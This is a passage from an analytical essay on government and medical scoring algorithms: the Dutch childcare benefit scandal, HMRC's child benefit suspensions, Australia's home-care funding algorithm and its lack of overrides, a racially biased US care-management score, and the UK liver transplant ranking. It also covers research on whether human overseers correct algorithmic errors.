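Officials also used nationality outside the model. A team set up in 2013 to fight organised fraud concentrated on childcare agencies and looked up applicants' nationalities when it received a tip. In two investigations it obtained the details of every applicant of a particular nationality. In July 2013 staff ordered a monthly list of all applicants' nationalities, to see whether claims from any one group were rising. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found these searches discriminatory too, but could not establish how often the monthly search ran, because the employee responsible had deleted the queries and the results, citing privacy rules. In 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, but in 2019 it admitted that this answer had been wrong or incomplete.

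The blacklist, known by its Dutch initials FSV, was a register in which the tax authority's staff recorded signs of possible fraud. The authority switched it off in February 2020 because it broke data protection law. Few people seem to have ended up on the register because of the model. Dienst Toeslagen compared 1,200 claims the model picked with 1,200 that officials checked for other reasons. Within a year of the check, staff had put 28 people from the first group on the register and 34 from the second.

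### How much of the harm came from the model

Between 2013 and 2019, the model selected about 26,000 childcare benefit claims and 67,000 rent benefit claims, made by just over 80,000 people. About 5,500 of them were later recognized as victims of the scandal. Blokker puts the number of parents involved at more than 35,000, so the model had selected fewer than one in six of those parents.

A comparison within the agency's sample supports the same conclusion. Of 500 childcare claims selected by the model, 146 belonged to people later recognised as victims, compared with 145 of 500 claims that officials had checked mainly because the parents received a lot of money. Officials treated the two groups much alike, although they more often marked the model-selected claims for a manual check of every future change (233 of 600 claims, against 186 of 600).

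The agency was investigating itself, although two outside professors reviewed the design and results. It also chose its sample by outcome, so these proportions do not hold for claimants in general. The larger limitation is that the study covered how officials treated people after selection, but not whether the model should have selected them. Some non-citizens presumably came under the strict law only because the model gave them a high score, and the study cannot show how many.

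The model affected who faced a check, and the law determined how much they owed if they failed it. The mother in the example would have owed €14,400 under the strict rule and €96 under a proportionate one, however the authority had selected her file. The discrimination was itself a wrong, even to non-citizens who passed the check and lost no money. A parliamentary inquiry's February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), found that the model had violated the rights to equal treatment and privacy, that it lacked statistically relevant risk indicators, and that nobody had corrected it for bias. Amnesty International, whose report is mostly about the model, calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal.

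### What happened to the families

Parents often had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes because they could no longer pay rent or a mortgage, and others lost their jobs, health or marriages. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each in compensation. Those payments total at least €570 million, excluding any payments to children or to parents whose cases were still pending.

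From 2015 onwards, the authorities also placed more than a thousand children of victims in care. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, compared victims' families with similar families who were not victims and found no sign that becoming a victim had made a child protection measure more likely. The comparison was needed because poor and single-parent families, which the scandal hit hardest, come into contact with child protection services more often than others anyway. Many people concluded that debts imposed by the tax authority had broken up these families, but the number of children placed in care isn't enough to establish that.

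This is good evidence against a large average effect. It doesn't rule out that debt led to some children's removal, because a few such cases would barely change the average. Matching makes families comparable only in characteristics that official registers record, which include little about how well a household was coping before the first demand arrived. If researchers match families on something that the debts themselves changed, such as later income, they also remove part of the effect they are trying to measure.

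### Why most people flagged for a rare fraud are honest

Even a fair and reasonably accurate fraud test will mostly flag honest people if fraud is rare. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 claims are fraudulent, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
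| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged claims, or about 15%, are fraudulent. The rest are false positives, honest people whom the test has flagged. There are so many of them because 5% of a very large group is more than 90% of a small one. In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent (the base rate), *s* the share of fraud the test catches, and *f* the share of honest claims it wrongly flags, then

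share of flagged claims that are fraudulent = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Flagging fewer honest claimants would improve the flags' accuracy more than catching more fraud would. A test that caught every fraud would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 15.4% to 16.8%, though an agency is most likely to boast about how much fraud it catches. For half of the flags to be correct, the agency would have to cut its error rate among honest claimants from 5% to about 0.9%.

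Such a test is still useful, because it reduces the number of files an official has to open to find one fraud from 100 to six or seven. Being flagged does little harm to the 49,500 honest people if it only means that someone looks at their file, but it does serious harm if it stops their income.

Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the claims the Dutch model picked. That rate appears much better than 15%, but it measures corrections, few of which involved proven fraud. Toeslagen imposed fines in 136 of the 26,054 childcare cases, about one in 190. The model was originally meant to find mistakes, which are far more common than fraud, and the parliamentary inquiry criticised the authority for confusing the two.

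Not every correction meant that there had been a mistake. The statistics do not distinguish parents who missed one letter from parents who had no right to the money. Dienst Toeslagen examined 100 childcare claims that the model had picked and officials had then stopped completely. Officials had written to 92 of these parents asking for information, and 88 had not replied in full. The law required the agency to send a reminder before stopping the benefit, but it sent one to only 6 of the 88.

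### How past checks distort the next model

A model trained to detect wrong claims needs examples of them, and an agency tends to find more examples in the groups it checks more. Suppose groups A and B each file 100,000 claims, and 1,000 of each group's claims are wrong. The agency has always distrusted group A, so it checks 10,000 of A's claims at random and only 1,000 of B's. It finds about 100 wrong claims in A and 10 in B.

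If the agency trains a model on all 200,000 claims and treats the unchecked ones as correct, group A will appear to have ten times group B's error rate, which will seem to justify the original suspicion. If the agency divides the next year's checks in the same proportion, it will get the same result. If it checks only the claims with the highest scores, as the Dutch authority did, nearly all the checks may go to group A, and the agency will learn almost nothing new about group B.

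Training only on checked claims avoids this error, since the rate among them is 1% in both groups. It doesn't help if officials are stricter with group A, or if A's members miss more letters because they move house more often. The "wrong" label would then partly measure how officials treated people. Checking a random sample of all claims every year, by the same standard and with proper reminders, would largely solve both problems, but officials would have to spend time on claims that are almost all fine.

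It is uncertain how far this happened in the Netherlands. The conditions for it existed, because staff kept adding examples from casework and the manual marks sent the same people back for repeated checks. But the citizenship indicator lost its predictive value in 2018 and dropped out of the childcare model, the opposite of what self-confirming suspicion should produce. The tax authority attributed this change to better public information and an improved application form. Other indicators, such as the age of the citizen service number, may also have carried the same information by then. The authority did not document the training before March 2016, so nobody can reconstruct the early rounds. NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

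### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but not all of them tell HMRC. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records, using ordinary data matching rather than a learned model, and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

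The results, in the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), show the base rate at work in real data. HMRC looked into 4,183 matches and found 2,245 of the claimants ineligible. The other 1,938, or 46%, either proved their eligibility or turned out to have a continuing job in Britain. These 1,938 people were only about 1% of the eligible claimants in the sample, so the match was far less prone to false positives than the imaginary test above. But the ineligible people it found were also only about 1% of the sample, and the two groups came out nearly equal in size. (Some of the "ineligible" may have been entitled, because HMRC also ended payments to people who never answered.)

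In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before contacting anyone, and removed 527 people who were evidently working in Britain. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it had to rely on temporary staff, so it moved the payroll check, which it judged too difficult for them, to the end of the process. The travel records also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only afterwards. By October it had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants and written to them asking for proof that they lived in the country. For people who had travelled to most of Europe, the letter was 14 pages long and had more than 70 questions.

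Some of these people had cancelled their trips but were still recorded as leaving, because airlines send passenger details before departure. Others had flown out and come home by ferry or train. A resident of Northern Ireland could fly from Belfast, return through Dublin and drive across the border, leaving a record of their departure but not their return.

Counts of the people wrongly caught differ. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* put the number of legitimate claimants at 15,000 or more. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports HMRC's statement to Parliament that payments had resumed for 17,048 of the 23,794, or 72%, by the end of December. Resuming a payment did not establish entitlement, though the figure is often taken as the number entitled, and HMRC confirmed most of the ineligible cases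 only in January and February. According to the National Audit Office, in April 2026 14,156 people (59%) were eligible or cleared by the payroll check, 9,010 (38%) were ineligible, and 628 were undecided. The 14,156 may also overstate the number entitled, since HMRC had begun to accept people's word over the telephone.

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because its staff made each suspension by hand. But every enquiry began with a suspension, and after the payroll check was removed, a match led almost directly to a stopped payment. Stopping payments before asking questions was HMRC's policy, which it could change without changing the software. Since March 2026 it has given people at least a month to reply before suspending payments. It has also restored the initial payroll check and added ferry and rail records.

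The British parents fared much better than the Dutch ones. Of those HMRC confirmed as eligible, 76% had received that confirmation by mid-November, and HMRC paid the arrears. It also estimates that the 23,794 enquiries will save £60 million in payments to people not entitled to them. Before the expansion, HMRC had predicted that eligible claimants would face a "small additional administrational burden", but some described to journalists sudden losses of income, demands for repayment, and the strain of proving where they lived. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

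## Australia's home-care algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

Australian assessors cannot correct the result when they think software has given an older person too little help at home. The help comes from Support at Home, a programme that began in November 2025 and pays for services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening so that people can stay out of nursing homes. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the health department had run the system unreasonably. No one has published a test of whether the software gives people the right amount of care.

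### From an interview to a budget

An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. Non-clinical staff can complete home-support assessments, while clinical staff carry out comprehensive assessments, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). One algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels, and a second sets the person's priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it is closer to the Arkansas formula than to the Dutch risk model.

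The algorithm's rules are based on experts' estimates of how much support a person with given assessment answers would need, and these estimates serve as a proxy for actual need. *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, a critique in the Hindustan Times, explains that the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, record the care they receive, and see which amounts lead to good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this.

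The critique also argues that errors compound because the questionnaire combines 11 established tests, each with its own error rate. If each test gave a wrong result for 5% of people, independently of the others, 43% of people would get at least one wrong result (1 − 0.95¹¹). But one wrong result may not change a person's level, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the number of tests isn't enough to determine how often the final level is wrong.

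Emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explain that a human official, the "assessment delegate", formally decides each person's level but must use the method in the rules, which relies on the algorithm. The delegate therefore has no legal power to alter the result. Social Mag reports that assessors still help to draw up the support plan and approve some services, within the limits that the software's result sets.

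The department's early guidance promised that assessors could override the algorithm, but the government removed that power before launch, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. A Senate hearing later established that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates about removing it.

### What a wrong level or a long wait costs

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) gives the annual budgets from July 2026. The last column shows what a person loses in a year if the software places them one level too low.

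| Correct level | Annual budget (A$) | Loss if placed one level lower (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,010 | n/a |
| 2 | 16,451 | 5,441 |
| 3 | 22,537 | 6,085 |
| 4 | 30,469 | 7,932 |
| 5 | 40,730 | 10,261 |
| 6 | 49,365 | 8,636 |
| 7 | 59,660 | 10,295 |
| 8 | 80,137 | 20,477 |

(Current budgets may be slightly higher, because subsidy rates rose in October to cover a pay increase for nurses, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Funding for Support at Home*.) The person loses 17% to 33% of the right budget. At an illustrative price of A$100 an hour, that would be roughly one to four hours of help a week. For someone who needs help to wash, losing one hour could mean having one shower a week instead of two.

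People who are given too low a priority wait longer for care. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Someone whose condition is stable may manage that long with help from relatives, but someone who is getting worse may need a different level of care by the time the money arrives. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that progressively paralyses the body, after the tool had repeatedly rated their cases as less urgent than they were.

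The queue exists because the government has not released enough funded places, or providers can't supply enough care. The second algorithm decides the order of the queue, so perfecting it would change who is at the front but not how many people wait. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 390,000 people were on ongoing packages at the end of June and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help. It also reports that more than 6,400 people died while waiting. Many of them were old and ill enough to have died anyway, so the figure doesn't measure deaths caused by the delay or by the algorithm.

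### What the Ombudsman examined

When the Ombudsman's investigation became public in April 2026, critics thought it was too narrow. HelloCare objected in *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) that he was investigating complaints about the tool rather than the tool itself. The patients' charity MND Australia feared in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that he would miss the central issue.

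His report, published on 26 October, went well beyond individual complaints to examine the system's legal basis, what the department had told the public, whom it had consulted, how it supervised the organisations that carry out assessments, and how it handled complaints. But EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The critics were right about that limit, so while his findings are strong evidence of bad administration, they are only weak evidence of how many people went without care they needed.

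Anderson found that the available information did not let the public learn how the tool turned answers into results, and he called it a "technological black box". The department had also failed to carry out the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on explaining and auditing automated decisions. In a passage quoted by Orange City Life, Anderson wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created.

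The department defended its preparation by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which had informed changes to the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Trials can show that assessors understand the questions and that people can answer them, but not that a given set of answers should be worth A$30,469 rather than A$40,730. The earlier trials also could not show what would happen once the final rules left assessors no way to correct a mistake.

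The most direct evidence of wrong results comes from people who asked for a review. Liao reports 989 requests since the tool became mandatory, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old arrangements. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, so it altered 59% of those it either upheld or changed. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. (These outcomes leave 65 of the 606 unexplained.)

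As with appeals against American insurers, this rate can't be applied to people who didn't request a review, and the small number of requests doesn't show that most people received the right level. Applicants often don't know the reasoning behind their score, and someone who needs help to dress would find it hard to dispute a decision by a government department. The rise from 170 to 989 may mean that more people are getting wrong results, or that more people are asking for reviews because assessors can no longer adjust results on the spot.

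Anderson made ten recommendations. The main one was that Parliament should let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. He also wanted a comprehensive review of the law and of the rules the algorithm depends on.

### The review routes on offer

The government had created an escalation route for complex cases in July, before the Ombudsman finished. Assessors can correct what goes into the system and refer results they think are wrong to the department, but the algorithm still sets the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which represents people who use aged care, called this "a sensible approach" and asked for details of how appeals would work. Anderson doubted that the route was enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

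On 6 October the department published information about the funding algorithm, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. On 16 October the government announced a review process for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due for publication in the first half of 2027. Ministers conceded that the system "isn't always getting it right". The department "noted" the recommendation on overrides without committing to act on it.

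Both routes help only after the algorithm has produced a wrong result, and only if somebody identifies the case as complex or exceptional. They would suit a person with a rare disease whose assessor knows the procedure, but would do little for someone with ordinary needs whose budget is A$6,000 too small.

### The case for forbidding overrides

The department has said that aged-care money is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. When assessors decide, two of them can disagree about how much help the same person needs, so the person's care depends on who assesses them. Articulate and persistent families can also push an assessor towards a higher level of care, and a rule that nobody can bend protects people who live alone and dislike making a fuss, who would otherwise get less.

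Overrides could also be expensive, because assessors see people's difficulties but don't pay for their care. The average gap between levels is about A$9,900, so raising a fifth of 390,000 recipients by one level would add about A$770 million a year to budgets. Because places are rationed, moving one person up the queue also moves others, whom the assessor never meets, further down.

The cost argument is weaker than it looks. If the higher levels are right, the A$770 million is the cost of needs the programme exists to meet, and the formula hides that cost. A government that can't afford this could lower every budget openly. It is also unclear whether money was the main constraint. According to Head Topics, a member of Parliament told the House that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and the minister blamed providers' lack of capacity. If he is right,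 overrides would cost less than calculated, but they would also do less good, because people who can't find a carer can't use a bigger budget.

The argument from consistency holds only if different assessors would enter the same answers for the same person. The algorithm gives identical results for identical answers, but assessors decide what to enter. The Ombudsman found that the department had not enforced its contractors' quality checks or verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026) quotes two experienced assessors who had left their jobs and who described cut corners, poor training and unrealistic workloads, with interviews moving to telephone and video. Two people who quit are a small and probably unhappy sample. Still, an assessor who can't see how someone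 gets out of a chair will enter less reliable answers, and the algorithm will process those answers like any others.

The ban on overrides may also make assessors' judgement harder to see. Assessors can correct the answers but not the outcome, so one who thinks the result is too low has a reason to revise borderline answers until the level rises. Auditors would then have no record of the disagreement to study, as they would with an override.

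Even if every answer is accurate, the formula treats people equally only if it accounts for the differences that matter. Two people may need the same help with meals and washing today, one after a stroke two years ago and the other in the early months of motor neurone disease. The special route for people with motor neurone disease fixes the rule for that diagnosis. Where possible, such a fix is better than an override because it reaches everyone with the condition, but it can't cover unusual combinations of illness, housing and family that nobody has thought to list.

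Lynda Henderson, one of the system's designers, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned the tool into a prescriptive algorithm. Her objection matters because a questionnaire that organises an interview well may be too coarse to settle a budget, though this doesn't prove that assessors' own judgements would be better. The Hindustan Times critique proposes treating the algorithm's result as a guide, allowing assessors to depart from it, and using the pattern of departures to improve the tool.

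### Whether people correct an algorithm's mistakes

Governments have long relied on human oversight as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies that called for it and argued that most lacked evidence that people could oversee algorithms effectively. Green found that people often fail to spot bad advice and that their presence can make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

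Later experiments give some support to his pessimism. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed cases with advice from a language model. All had received training in AI and were free to ignore the advice. The half who saw only sound advice scored 84.9%, while the half who saw errors that the researchers had planted in some of the cases scored 73.3%. The experiment was small and used written cases, but the doctors followed wrong advice even though they had far more training than many assessors have.

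Overseers are no better at catching unfairness. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025), 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

When people do depart from the advice, they may do so in the wrong cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. Judged by defendants' later misconduct, 90% of the judges made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm than it would have made. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently by using relevant information that it lacked. *If You Give a Judge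 a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for black moderate-risk defendants than for white ones.

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a right one, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) found that the gap between the shares of black and white children selected for investigation was 9% under the staff's decisions and would have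 been 20% under the algorithm alone.

A randomised trial of 1,891 cases in a Wisconsin court also favoured human judgement. The court varied whether the judge saw a risk score. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing the score did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse.

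These results conflict less than they seem to. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better judges than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better judge.

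Whether an override would help in Australia therefore depends on an error rate that nobody has measured. Suppose the algorithm puts 100 people in every 1,000 at the wrong level, and assessors who can override it correct 60 of those errors. If they also wrongly change 5% of the 900 correct results, or 45, total errors fall from 100 to 85. If they wrongly change 10%, or 90, total errors rise to 130. The break-even point is 6.7%. If the algorithm is instead wrong about 300 people in 1,000 and assessors again correct 60% of the errors, they can wrongly change up to a quarter of the correct results and still reduce total errors.

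An assessor is more like the Allegheny staff than the doctors reading cases on paper, because she has talked to the applicant and knows things that the questionnaire leaves out. The Australian formula also codifies expert estimates, whereas the bail algorithms are based on records of what defendants later did, so there is less reason to presume that it is more accurate than an expert who has met the applicant. Both points favour allowing an override, but they are arguments by analogy, and the independent review could replace them with evidence. Two clinicians who haven't seen the algorithm's results could separately assess each applicant in a random sample, which would show how often clinicians disagree with the algorithm and with one another. Following the same applicants for a year would show whether the clinicians' or the algorithm's estimates were more accurate.

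### What an override would need

An assessor needs legal authority to replace the algorithm's result at the time of the assessment, because an override has no effect if the law recognizes only the formula's result. She needs enough time to notice that something is wrong and write down why. She also needs to know which answers produced the result, because otherwise she can't tell a mistake from a difference of opinion. And she must be able to disagree without being penalized. UnitedHealth's staff could formally override the program's prediction, but they risked discipline if they did.

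Assessors could also record the level they expect before they see the algorithm's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing its suggestion. The Kentucky result is a reason for auditors to check who benefits from overrides, since overrides can correct the formula for some people but also bring back the favouritism it was supposed to remove.

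Opposition senator Anne Ruston has introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change the result, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. A Senate committee has also called for an override at the point of assessment. These changes would provide the authority and some of the information, but the organisations that employ the assessors would have to provide the time. Those organisations work under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, which the department awarded in December 2024, almost a year before the programme began.

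## Scores that rank patients for scarce medical care

A test of Australia's home-care algorithm would show how well it estimates the help people need. But a score can also accurately estimate the wrong thing. One American score predicted how much patients' care would cost, although hospitals wanted to know how ill the patients were. The score that ranks British patients for donated livers estimates how much life a transplant would add, but only over five years.

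### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments with their doctors. Places are expensive, so they use software to pick out the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used commercial tool. Outsiders can rarely see how such products work, but these researchers had the tool's inputs, predictions and objective, as well as the patients' medical records.

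The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

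The score understated Black patients' need relative to white patients'. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. In effect, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same help.

The tool was nevertheless good at predicting cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. In symbols, a score *R* treats the two groups alike on an outcome *Y* if

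E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

that is, if people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. This was roughly true when *Y* was cost and false when *Y* was illness.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so spending did not accurately reflect how sick they were. People with little money find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, even if they have insurance. Discrimination and distrust of doctors also reduce the care that Black patients receive. Low spending produced a low score whether a patient was healthy or had gone without treatment. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent Black patients from receiving lower scores than equally sick white patients.

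### What a better objective would change

To estimate how many Black patients the score had displaced, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A repaired score would probably not produce such a large change. The swaps brought in only Black patients, although some white patients below the line were also very ill, and they relied on illness records from the year the tool was meant to predict. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, which gives a more realistic comparison. The highest-scoring 3% were 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions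 model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

Doctors had the discretion that Australian assessors lack, but it made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled. That share was 19.2%. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the gap is small enough to be chance. If the doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the share would have been 26.9%.

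The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million people, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the model's inputs and training method but changed the objective to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for need, and it probably understates need among people with poor access to care, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes.

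The software predicted cost, as its makers had designed it to do. They chose cost, as most of the industry did, partly because the programmes were supposed to save money. The inequality in spending came from the health system and the society around it. The study did not measure how many patients became more ill because they missed a place in a programme, so the size of the harm to their health is unknown.

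Researchers now ask about the objective more often. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, but it also describes cost prediction as still common in care management. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use are biased. The standard checks may not help, because cost would have passed them as a reliable and well-measured quantity, according to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026). The manufacturer planned to put a better objective into a later version, but one company's plan is weak evidence about the tools that other hospitals use.

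### How Britain ranks patients for a liver

Before March 2018, livers donated in Britain went first to the transplant centre in the donor's area, where doctors gave them to patients according to estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, 2024). NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, then introduced a single national ranking of patients for livers from donors whose brains had died. These are about half of all donated livers, according to the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity. Doctors at the nearest centre still choose who gets the rest. Children, people whose livers have suddenly failed and people who need several organs receive livers through separate routes.

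The authority considered three aims for allocating livers. Giving each liver to the sickest patient keeps deaths on the waiting list low, but the sickest may not live long after the operation. Giving it to the patient who would live longest afterwards gets the most use from the organ, but leaves the sickest to die. The authority chose the third aim, which is to give the liver to the patient whose life it would extend the most. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in a simulation before the change, this rule reduced deaths on the waiting list and maximised years of life.

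The resulting formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. One statistical model estimates the patient's chance *S*₁(*t*) of being alive *t* years from now with this particular liver, and another estimates the chance *S*₀(*t*) without a transplant. The score is the area between the two curves over the first five years:

score = ∫₀⁵ [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)] d*t*

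The score is the number of the next five years that a patient can expect to live with the transplant, minus the number they can expect to live without it. Suppose patient A is 30 and patient B is 62. The first three rows below show their scores. The last three extend the count to ten years, using illustrative survival estimates.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years with transplant, out of 5 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
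| Expected years without transplant, out of 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gain over 5 years | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Expected years with transplant, out of 10 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Expected years without transplant, out of 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Gain over 10 years | 6.0 | 5.6 |

Patient B gets the liver because the score counts only five years of survival. Counting ten years would put patient A first. If the transplant would keep A alive for 40 years, the score ignores 35 of them.

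The five-year cap also means that the formula, which was designed to measure how much patients would benefit from a transplant, barely distinguishes between them on that basis and mostly measures need. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most can expect roughly 4.5 of the five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how soon patients would die without a transplant.

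The designers chose five years because their data covered only that long. A patient group had warned officials in 2015 that the limit would understate what younger people stood to gain and ignore how many more years they lose if they die.

### Younger patients and patients with cancer

Under the new score, younger patients' waits grew longer relative to older patients', as the patient group had feared. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that people aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than people over 60. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports a gap of 156 days between younger patients and the over-60s under the new score.

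Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill" they were. Younger people do receive transplants, and some get livers that fall outside the national ranking, so waiting times alone can't confirm his claim. In the same investigation, the newspaper reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually used a web calculator that a surgeon had built to work out how her age affected her score.

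Meredith also found that her doctors could not override the score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* (2025) states that doctors make the final decision, but they decide only whether to accept a liver for the patient at the top of the list. If they refuse, the next patient gets the offer. They cannot move one of their own patients up the list. Patients may challenge the information used about them, and the authority promises to explain its response.

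*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to a different fault, which harmed patients with liver cancer. The model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. That lowered the predicted benefit of a transplant for patients with cancer, and for most of the scheme's first three years they rarely got livers through the score. The authority had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways, which would explain the result.

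In a published reply, relayed in a reader's comment on the essay, the score's defenders argued that younger people with cancer often have livers that still work fairly well, and may do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify giving some of them lower priority, but it does not make it plausible that cancer lengthens life. The authority updated the models in October 2022. Seven months later it removed the effect of one new factor, whether the patient was in hospital.

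### Whether the score saved lives

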